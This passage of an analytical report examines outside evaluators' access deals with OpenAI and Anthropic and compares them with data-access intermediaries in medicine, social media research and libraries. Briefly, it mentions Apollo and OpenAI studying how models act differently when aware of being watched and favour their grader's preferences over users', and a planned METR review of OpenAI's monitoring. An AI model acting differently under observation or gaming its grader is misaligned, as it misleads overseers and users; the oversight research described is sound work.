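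**Transluce** published its terms on 13 November, three days before OpenAI's announcement. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's premises from early December. Six weeks is about thirty working days, less the holidays, which is more than the twenty that Charnock and colleagues treat as a minimum for tests of dangerous capabilities. Transluce's staff can also run some of their own tools and tests on the models. They can request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

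Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs, devices and workspace. OpenAI has to approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can take a dispute from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or it can go directly to the committee.

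The publication terms are weaker. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property and "other non-public information", a phrase that could cover almost everything an evaluator sees inside the company. Transluce also can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, though it has access to at least one. An outside view would add most for those models, since nobody else can test them. The board's committee will receive the unredacted report. This partly makes up for the restrictions, since people with authority over OpenAI will read what was removed, but only if they are willing to act on it.

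Transluce says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". It hopes for broader access in early 2027, and it has agreed with OpenAI that they intend to follow up then, though the details are not final.

**METR and Goodfire.** Within the one training run, METR can set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

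Goodfire's researchers will analyse a model's internals, which requires AL3 access on Charnock and colleagues' scale. OpenAI says its own researchers are the primary audience and that Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work proceeds. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire therefore appears to have the deepest technical access of the groups but the weakest role as a public check.

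Critics have focused on the evaluators' limited access to OpenAI's staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may well discourage employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

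Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI started them voluntarily and the groups are credible, but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI has presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which may be right, since those commitments are less demanding than the pledge.

### Measured against the Forum's conditions

Neither lab meets all five of the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators, which are a convenient standard because the Forum published them before most of these deals.

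| Forum's condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Says evaluators should hold no shares in it and not depend on it, but pays Accenture, a major customer | Doesn't pay Transluce; approves Transluce's staff; has rules on conflicts and cooling-off periods |
| Different viewpoints | METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with others in early talks | Four groups, mostly on separate questions |
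| Transparency | No veto over METR's conclusions, but can require redaction of certain sensitive findings | Can request redaction of confidential information; bars Transluce from publishing on internal-only models; lets Apollo and Transluce describe the limits |
| Protection from retaliation | Can revoke any authority METR has, as Gyges objects | No redaction of Apollo's findings merely because they are unfavourable; Transluce can appeal to a board committee |
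| Access | For METR, close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Set separately for each assessment, with no internal Slack |

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to what the Forum wants, which is access equal to that of senior staff who do similar work. Accenture probably fails the Forum's first condition, which bars an evaluator from having other significant business with the lab. OpenAI's pilots fall furthest short on access. They do better on appeals, at least for Transluce, which can appeal to the superiors of the people it is assessing.

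METR negotiated with both labs within a few weeks. It got something near the Forum's standard from one and a single training run from the other. METR's skill and reputation were the same in both cases, so much of the difference must come from what each lab was willing to give. This suggests that a better negotiator might not have changed OpenAI's offer, though METR may also have asked the two labs for different things.

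Transluce, which chairs the Forum, accepted terms below the Forum's conditions less than two months after the letter. Six weeks inside OpenAI may well be worth more than holding out for better terms, but a lab can now point out that the Forum's own chair was prepared to start with less. Apollo also signed terms that it considered inadequate. With four groups on the list, Transluce and Apollo would each have known that OpenAI could go ahead without them.

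The labs have also begun to write common terms themselves. OpenAI's announcement sets out protocols for its embedded assessments under six headings, including dispute resolution, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. An intermediary that arrives in 2027 may end up amending OpenAI's template instead of proposing its own.

### The risk to employees who help

Greenblatt had two named allies inside Anthropic. An ally at a lab can lose their job for helping outsiders, as events at OpenAI in October showed.

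OpenAI fired three safety researchers. In a statement on 9 October, it said an internal investigation had found violations of its rules for sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* reports that the researchers replied that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs. They accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Dent's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (2026) reports that they also disputed their dismissals in an open letter and warned of a "chilling" effect on colleagues.

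Both accounts could be true. A researcher whose job is to work with evaluators can still tell them something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce its rules more readily against people who have embarrassed it. Either way, an OpenAI employee thinking of forwarding an outsider's request memo now has a reason to check with a lawyer first. The list of approved employees in Apollo's November agreement may be a sensible answer, since the people on it at least know they are allowed to talk, though it also lets OpenAI decide who those people are.

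An outside group with a friendly contact at a lab has good reason to make the arrangement official early. The agreement could list the employees who may share information and the kinds they may share without asking permission. It could also commit the lab to raising any complaint about a disclosure with the evaluator as well as the employee. An agent would have a further reason to insist on this, because it would approach the same few employees for many clients, and if one were dismissed, all of those clients could lose their contact.

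### Refusals, silence and timing

The cases above are mostly successes, which probably makes direct negotiation look more effective than it is. Suppose forty groups ask labs for special access and ten get it. If nine of those ten publish their terms, but only three of the thirty others mention being turned down, the success rate among public cases is 75 per cent (nine of twelve), while the real rate is 25 per cent.

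Redwood may be a case of this kind. In September it was in talks with OpenAI and had just helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, but it wasn't among the four groups in November. OpenAI may have turned it down, Redwood may have disliked the terms, or the talks may have gone on for longer.

Groups also have reasons to keep quiet about their access. In July several people, including one from METR, publicly debated this. Some argued that known access makes a group a target for hackers and leads other groups to press the lab for the same access, so discretion makes outside access less of a burden for labs. Others thought it very bad that evaluators might have agreed not to raise problems with their access in public, and pointed out that a lab can easily turn down extra requests.

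The second view seems stronger, at least for evaluators, because their readers need to know what the evaluators could test. But some groups are likely to behave as the first describes. The METR researcher guessed that METR would normally complain to the lab privately before a model's release and publicly only afterwards, unless poor access left it unable to rule out an imminent catastrophe. Apollo's lack of an exemption from Fable's safeguards became known only because it came up in that discussion.

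The successful groups are also unusual in having already worked with the companies. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. Apollo and OpenAI had studied together how a model's awareness of being watched affects its behaviour, and how reinforcement learning makes models favour their grader's preferences over their users'. The five interpretability researchers from the earlier example have no such history, so these agreements don't show what they would get if they wrote to OpenAI.

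It is hard to credit the groups' own negotiating for the results, because the deals followed the Hugging Face breach, the chief executives' pledges, the White House Accord and the Forum's letter. The letter can't have produced the Accenture deal, which Anthropic announced the day the letter appeared. It may have helped the later groups, and the permissions Apollo and Transluce got to describe their terms are close to what the Forum had asked for. If it did help, a coalition was responsible for part of what these groups appear to have negotiated directly.

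Almost all the access in these agreements is for evaluating the lab's own models, training and safeguards. A group that wants to use a lab's best unreleased model as an assistant, for research of its own choosing, has very little precedent to cite. The nearest is Greenblatt's contract, which he got for a project on one of Anthropic's models.

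## Intermediary bodies in medicine, social media research and libraries

Other fields have had intermediary bodies long enough for their results to be judged. Drug companies hold detailed records of clinical trials, Facebook holds data on what its users read and share, and publishers control the journals that universities need. In each case, researchers or librarians have tried to get access through a body that represents many of them or selects who gets access. Some of these bodies publish the number of requests they received and the outcomes, but AI labs don't publish this for special access to their models.

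### Clinical trial data

A published paper on a drug trial mostly reports averages. To check the paper's conclusions or combine the trial with others, a researcher needs each participant's anonymised record, and the company that paid for the trial usually owns those records.

The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, founded in 2011, gives outside researchers clinical trial records from a few companies, mainly Johnson & Johnson. *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) describes the process. A researcher submits a proposal, and several clinical researchers at YODA review it without knowing who sent it or who is funding it. They check that it has a scientific purpose and that the data could answer its question. The company, which doesn't see the applicant's name either, reports whether the data exist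 and can be anonymised, and whether it is already doing a similar analysis. Yale makes the final decision. The researcher's institution then signs a one-year agreement, and the researcher normally works on a secure platform that doesn't allow downloads. The companies pay for the whole process.

YODA is therefore a mediator to which companies have delegated the decision. Vivli, a non-profit platform that listed 8,711 studies from 59 contributors in October 2026, leaves companies more control. Its staff check the form, the company that owns the data checks whether it can fulfil the request, and an independent panel or scientific committee judges the proposal, though requests for some studies skip a step. A company can also refuse a request, as *Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency's "Consultation on proposals for legislative changes"* notes.

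The figures below come from Ross and colleagues, Johnson & Johnson's *Ten years of YODA* (2024) and Vivli (2026). Vivli also lists 228 requests in progress, which the table leaves out. With those included, Vivli's categories add up to more than its total, so some must overlap.

| Body and date | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn or closed | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YODA, Johnson & Johnson data, August 2018 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
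| YODA, Johnson & Johnson data, November 2024 | – | 433 | – | – | 154 |
| Vivli, October 2026 | 2,233 | 1,054 | 281 | 865 | 646 |

YODA's record of no refusals overstates how open it was, because much of the selection happened earlier. By August 2018, researchers had asked about 207 trials that weren't on YODA's list. Of those, 83 were unavailable, most often because the trial was still running or had ended less than 18 months before. On Vivli, researchers withdrew three times as many requests as the platform and its contributors refused. Some will have changed their plans, but others probably gave up because the process was long.

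Getting the data often did not lead to a publication. Of the 82 YODA projects that had data by August 2018, 11 had published and 19 had stopped because the researchers ran out of time or lacked the statistical skill to work on the secure platform. Later figures look better, partly because papers take years to publish.

Outsiders also remained a minority among the people using these trials. *Metrics of Primary and Secondary Publications of Clinical Trials With Data Shared*, by Taherifard, Hakimian and colleagues, found 1,699 follow-up papers based on 294 of the Johnson & Johnson trials that YODA shares. The original investigators wrote 69 per cent of them, and other people wrote the other 530. Johnson & Johnson had counted only 154 papers from YODA projects at about the same date, so most of the 530 probably came about in some other way, such as by working with the company.

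### Asking a platform or asking the company

*Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (Siebert, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a direct comparison of the two routes. The team randomly selected 62 trials from the 292 main studies behind new medicines the EU approved between 2017 and 2019, and asked the 40 sponsors for the data. They got it for 10 trials, after a median of 253 days. Nine requests went through a platform and four of those succeeded, compared with six of the other 53.

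That is 44 per cent against 11 per cent, but the platform requests were probably more likely to succeed anyway, because a company that has joined a platform has already agreed to share something, and the most common reason for not sharing was that the study was still under way. The difference between the two platforms may be more informative. YODA provided data from all three trials requested, while Vivli provided data from one of six. Pfizer refused one of the Vivli requests for insufficient scientific merit, although a journal had reviewed and accepted the research plan before the team asked for any data. Three trials from a single company are too few to prove much, but they fit the expectation that a body that decides on requests itself gets researchers more data than one that passes requests along.

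YODA wasn't faster, though. Its three datasets arrived nearly seventeen months after the team first requested them, because they weren't on the platform at the time of that request. In an earlier study of epilepsy trials, *Exploring changes over time and characteristics associated with data retrieval*, companies took a median of 363 days to respond, and the one trial obtained through a shared platform, then newly launched, took 364. Approval may have become quicker since. Roche's data statement in *Werner helicase inhibitor for advanced microsatellite instability solid tumors* gives two to five months for approval through Vivli, after which the company still has to anonymise the records.

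Requests for trials listed on a platform usually succeed. In a separate project, Siebert and colleagues had already received agreement for 90 per cent of 62 trials picked at random from the main platforms. Getting a company to list its trials is harder. *The state of individual participant data sharing for the highest-revenue medicines* (Modi, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited 316 trials behind the thirty best-selling drugs of 2021 and could confirm that 64 per cent were open to requests. The rate was higher among companies that used independent platforms than among those that handled requests themselves. Modi argues in Flinders University's *Data sharing is patient caring* that outside management could increase transparency and reduce conflicts of interest. This could explain the higher rate, but companies that are willing to share are also more likely to join a platform, and the audit can't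 separate the two explanations.

A written policy alone did little to secure access to data. Siebert and colleagues couldn't get the data for 52 trials, and 40 of those trials belonged to companies that had a data-sharing policy. A standard access policy for an AI lab would likely do just as little unless someone outside the lab can check how the lab handles requests.

Trial records differ from AI models in ways that make YODA's job easier. A company prepares a dataset once and can then share it with many researchers at little extra cost, and the main danger is that someone identifies a patient. YODA can ignore who the applicant is, but a lab has to consider it, because the harm someone could do with a helpful-only model depends on who they are and how well they guard their login. A model also needs computing capacity for every user, and it goes out of date. Data from a 2017 trial is about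 as useful after a 253-day wait as before, but a group that asked for Claude Fable 5 at its launch in June 2026 and waited that long would get it in February 2027, when it would be two versions behind.

Several of the platforms' practices would carry over well to AI. Vivli uses one contract for all researchers, which it negotiated at length with the companies and which researchers can't change. This avoids separate negotiations, but the terms won't suit everyone. Vivli also publishes its refusals in *Reasons for Denial* (2026), which lists the company, the title of the proposal and the reason. The list includes three Pfizer studies of Crohn's disease that fell outside the company's sharing policy. A similar list for AI labs would show how often direct requests fail, which is impossible to tell while only the successful groups publish their terms.

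YODA's experience also suggests preparing access only when someone requests it. Johnson & Johnson mostly anonymised trials in response to requests, and researchers had asked for 68 per cent of the trials on YODA's list by 2018. On platforms that prepared data in advance, researchers had asked for about 15 per cent. Demand can be very low even for data that seem important. Medtronic, YODA's first partner, shared its trials of a bone-growth protein and received four requests in all. It stopped offering the data when no more came after January 2014. An intermediary for AI models should estimate how many researchers would use a form of access before asking a lab to build it.

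### Social Science One and Facebook

Facebook's data resemble closed models more than trial records do. The company runs a constantly changing service, only its engineers can extract the data, and research findings may embarrass it.

In 2018 the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily founded Social Science One to get around companies' fear of leaks and academics' fear of censorship. A few senior academics signed confidentiality agreements, learned what data Facebook had, and accepted limits on what they could publish. Other researchers would apply for the data and publish without Facebook's approval. The Social Science Research Council (2019), an American non-profit, organised outside peer review and ethics review of the proposals, and eight philanthropic organisations funded the programme. This design dealt with several of the conflicts that a negotiator for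 AI researchers would face, because the people who knew Facebook's secrets weren't competing for the data and the grant money didn't come from Facebook.

It failed at a simpler point, because Facebook didn't deliver all the promised data. The first dataset was to cover web addresses shared on Facebook. By August 2019, more than a year after the programme opened, the 83 chosen scholars had received "only a portion of what they were told they could expect", according to the funders' statement quoted in Reuters' *Researchers studying Facebook's impact on democracy threaten to quit* (2019). Facebook told BuzzFeed News that it had close to 20 employees on the project and that the technical challenge was greater than it had anticipated. It may well have underestimated the challenge, because protecting users' privacy in such data is hard.

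The funders gave Facebook until 30 September and recommended winding the project down if it missed the deadline. *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (2019) said that the council would immediately pause all reviews, pay existing grants in full and not ask for any money back. That was fair to the researchers, but it also shows that the threat was weak, because the funders could only withdraw money meant for academics, which would have mattered little to Facebook.

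Facebook missed the deadline. In December the project's European advisers complained publicly that scholars had received only a "URL light" dataset of very limited scientific value. Social Science One's *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* added that the funders had begun to withdraw. Facebook released the full dataset in February 2020. It covered about 38 million web addresses, and Facebook had added random noise to the counts to protect users.

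In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data it had given researchers left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it couldn't infer. An Italian researcher had noticed that the numbers didn't match a report Facebook had published. By then some scholars had spent more than a year on analyses that they had to redo or abandon. Social Science One could choose researchers and protect their right to publish, but it couldn't make Facebook deliver on time and had no independent copy of the data to check Facebook's version against.

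Researchers who study AI models face the same danger when a lab gives them a special version, since they can't easily tell whether it is the one they asked for. If the model is also on sale, they can send the same prompts through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers, which an intermediary could do routinely for all its clients. That doesn't work for unreleased models. The privacy problem that delayed Facebook is smaller for a lab, unless researchers want records of what its customers typed. Misuse is a much bigger problem, because a model could help someone build a weapon and Facebook's counts of shared web addresses could not.

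### The 2020 election studies

Facebook negotiated its next large academic project directly with researchers, but the project grew out of introductions made through Social Science One, the intermediary that had struggled to get data. King and Persily recommended two professors, Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, to the company. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, the two then invited fellow members of Social Science One to join them, and nearly everyone agreed.

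The 17 academics helped design experiments that changed what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, which no outsider could have done alone. But they never handled the raw data. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* explains that employees of Meta (called Facebook until 2021) ran the analyses. The academics had the final say over the papers' conclusions.

The arrangement included an observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to document the process and judge how independent the academics were. Wagner found that the studies were rigorous, transparent and trustworthy, and that Meta mostly kept its promises. Wagner nevertheless concluded that the project was not a model for future collaborations because it had produced "independence by permission", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

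Wagner's account of the schedule shows how Meta could influence the project without changing any results. Meta's researchers expected the experiments on users' feeds to find only small effects, and they pushed to finish those papers first. Wagner suggested that this could be read as an attempt to make the first headlines reassuring, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* When four papers appeared in July 2023, two years later than planned, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, presented them as further evidence that the platforms' key features alone did little political harm. Some of the academics disagreed with his interpretation, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*.

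The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026 work under similar permission. Their contracts cover redaction, but a lab could also affect what the public hears by choosing which model or training run an evaluator looks at first. An access agreement could let the evaluator set the order of the work and bar the lab from publishing its comments before the report.

Wagner's role may be the most useful thing to copy. Wagner didn't negotiate access, choose the researchers or write any of the papers reporting the findings. An intermediary could place a similar observer with each embedded team to record what the evaluators asked for, what the lab gave them and how long it took. This would cost far less than running a selection panel. It would also give readers evidence about the evaluators' independence that doesn't come from the evaluators themselves, which critics of METR and the AI Evaluator Forum have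 found missing. But an observer would also need the lab's permission, and a lab with something to hide could refuse.

### Article 40 and the EU's planned intermediary

European law has since tried to give researchers a right to platform data, so that they no longer depend on the companies' permission. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, lets approved researchers demand internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content. Researchers must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure, according to the European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access researchers* (2025).

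A researcher can apply through the regulator in their own country or directly to the regulator in the country where the platform is established. The platform's regulator decides in either case, as the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* explains. The platform may ask for changes to the request and can call for mediation, which may take up to 65 working days. Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver* gives a maximum of 175 working days, or close to nine months, for the whole process, with an answer on the application within four months.

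That time limit is long for a researcher who wants access to a new AI model, but Social Science One's scholars had no binding deadline for Facebook to meet.

Many people expected a separate organisation to do some of this work. In 2022 a working group of the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, called for an independent intermediary body. Platforms that signed the EU's code on disinformation that year promised to help develop and fund a third party to vet researchers and their proposals. The plan would have given platforms one expert body to deal with and spared regulators from judging research methods. In 2023 the observatory started a group to design the body. But the Act had already given the power to approve researchers to the regulators, who were doing the vetting themselves when the route opened in October 2025. No independent body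 appears to have taken over any of the vetting by May 2026.

By 19 May 2026 the regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for data from social media platforms, and some concerned the platforms' AI features. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that the regulators were still assessing them and writing guidance for applicants. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports that no researcher had yet obtained any data. The route had been open for fewer than 175 working days, so this doesn't prove that it has failed. But researchers had been waiting for the access the Act provides for since it entered into force in November 2022, three and a half years earlier.

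The same article also gives researchers a weaker right, to data that anyone can see on a platform, which has been in use for longer. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, describes inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data in the first year of that right. The Commission has since opened several proceedings over it and fined X, and AliExpress has made binding commitments. Social Science One lacked this kind of enforcement, and neither an agent nor a coalition of AI researchers could supply it, however well they negotiated.

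The EU's rules for AI models are weaker on who chooses the researchers. Under Article 40 a public authority decides whether a researcher qualifies, whereas the Code of Practice for AI lets each lab select its own evaluators. Extending the Article 40 approach to AI models would take more than a small amendment to the law. A platform can meet a request by handing over a dataset, but a lab would have to keep a particular version of a model running, supply computing capacity and watch for misuse for as long as the research lasted. A regulator would also need staff who could tell a genuine security objection from an excuse.

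### Libraries and journal publishers

University libraries have the most experience of bargaining as a group. Large publishers sell access to all their journals in one bundle, which costs much less than the separate subscriptions would. For a long time each university knew only its own price, because publishers insisted on clauses that forbade libraries to tell anyone what they paid (LSE Impact Blog, 2014).

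Bergstrom, Courant and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating big deal journal bundles*, obtained the contracts through public-records laws, which let citizens request documents from state universities. Elsevier, the largest publisher, went to court in Washington state to argue that its prices were trade secrets, and contested another request in Texas. The University of Virginia Library's *Weekend Big Deal Longread for Friday, Sept. 13, 2019* (2019) reports that the authorities rejected both challenges. The contracts showed that prices differed widely between institutions. In 2009 the University of Michigan paid Elsevier about $2.2 million for its bundle, while the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which is similar in size, paid about $1.2 million.

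This is good evidence that a buyer who can't see other contracts may get much worse terms without knowing it. It supports asking labs for permission to share access agreements. But publicity can hurt whoever has the best deal, since a seller who must show everyone the same terms may stop making exceptions. American public-records laws may require disclosure of some agreements between AI labs and state universities, even if those agreements have a confidentiality clause, so an intermediary could collect those first. A private non-profit institute has no such duty, so its contract stays secret unless the lab agrees to disclose it.

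Libraries also form consortia, which negotiate one contract for many campuses. The University of California's dispute with Elsevier is the best-known test of whether such a group can refuse a publisher's deal. The university wanted one contract to cover both reading Elsevier's journals and making its own researchers' articles free for everyone to read. When talks failed in February 2019, it let its subscription lapse, and that July Elsevier cut off access to new articles. The two sides signed a new agreement in March 2021 that gave the university most of what it wanted on open publication.

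Several things made that threat credible. The university's ten campuses had been paying Elsevier more than $10 million a year, and one negotiating team could stop the payments for all of them. Its researchers could manage without a contract for a while because they kept access to most older articles and could borrow newer ones from other libraries or find free copies online. Elsevier also needed them as authors and editors. The university produces nearly a tenth of American research papers, and in August 2019 about thirty of its scientists suspended their work as editors for Elsevier's Cell Press journals until the two sides reached a deal. Few other buyers had these advantages, and a small college that cancelled alone would have inconvenienced its own staff more than Elsevier.

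Groups that want research access to AI models can at best turn down a deal and study models whose weights are public, which does the lab little harm. The funders of Social Science One were in a worse position, because their threat hurt the researchers they were trying to help.

Universities that buy chatbot subscriptions for whole campuses are an exception, because labs would notice the lost revenue if they cancelled. A consortium of them could ask for research access as part of the purchase, such as the right to fine-tune a model or to study it without the usual refusals. Its negotiators would need to decide beforehand whether they were prepared to cancel, which would anger students and staff who use the chatbot every day. They would also need a competing lab to switch to. Switching would be easier for them than for libraries, because another lab's chatbot will do for most coursework, whereas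 a library can't replace a missing article with another publisher's journals.

Research is harder to protect in a dispute over model access than in one over journals. The University of California kept the articles it had already paid for when it cancelled its subscription, but a team that loses access to a closed model halfway through an experiment keeps only its prompts and the model's saved answers, and may never be able to run the same test again. A consortium that wanted to bargain by threatening to cancel its subscriptions would therefore need a clause that let current projects continue during a dispute.
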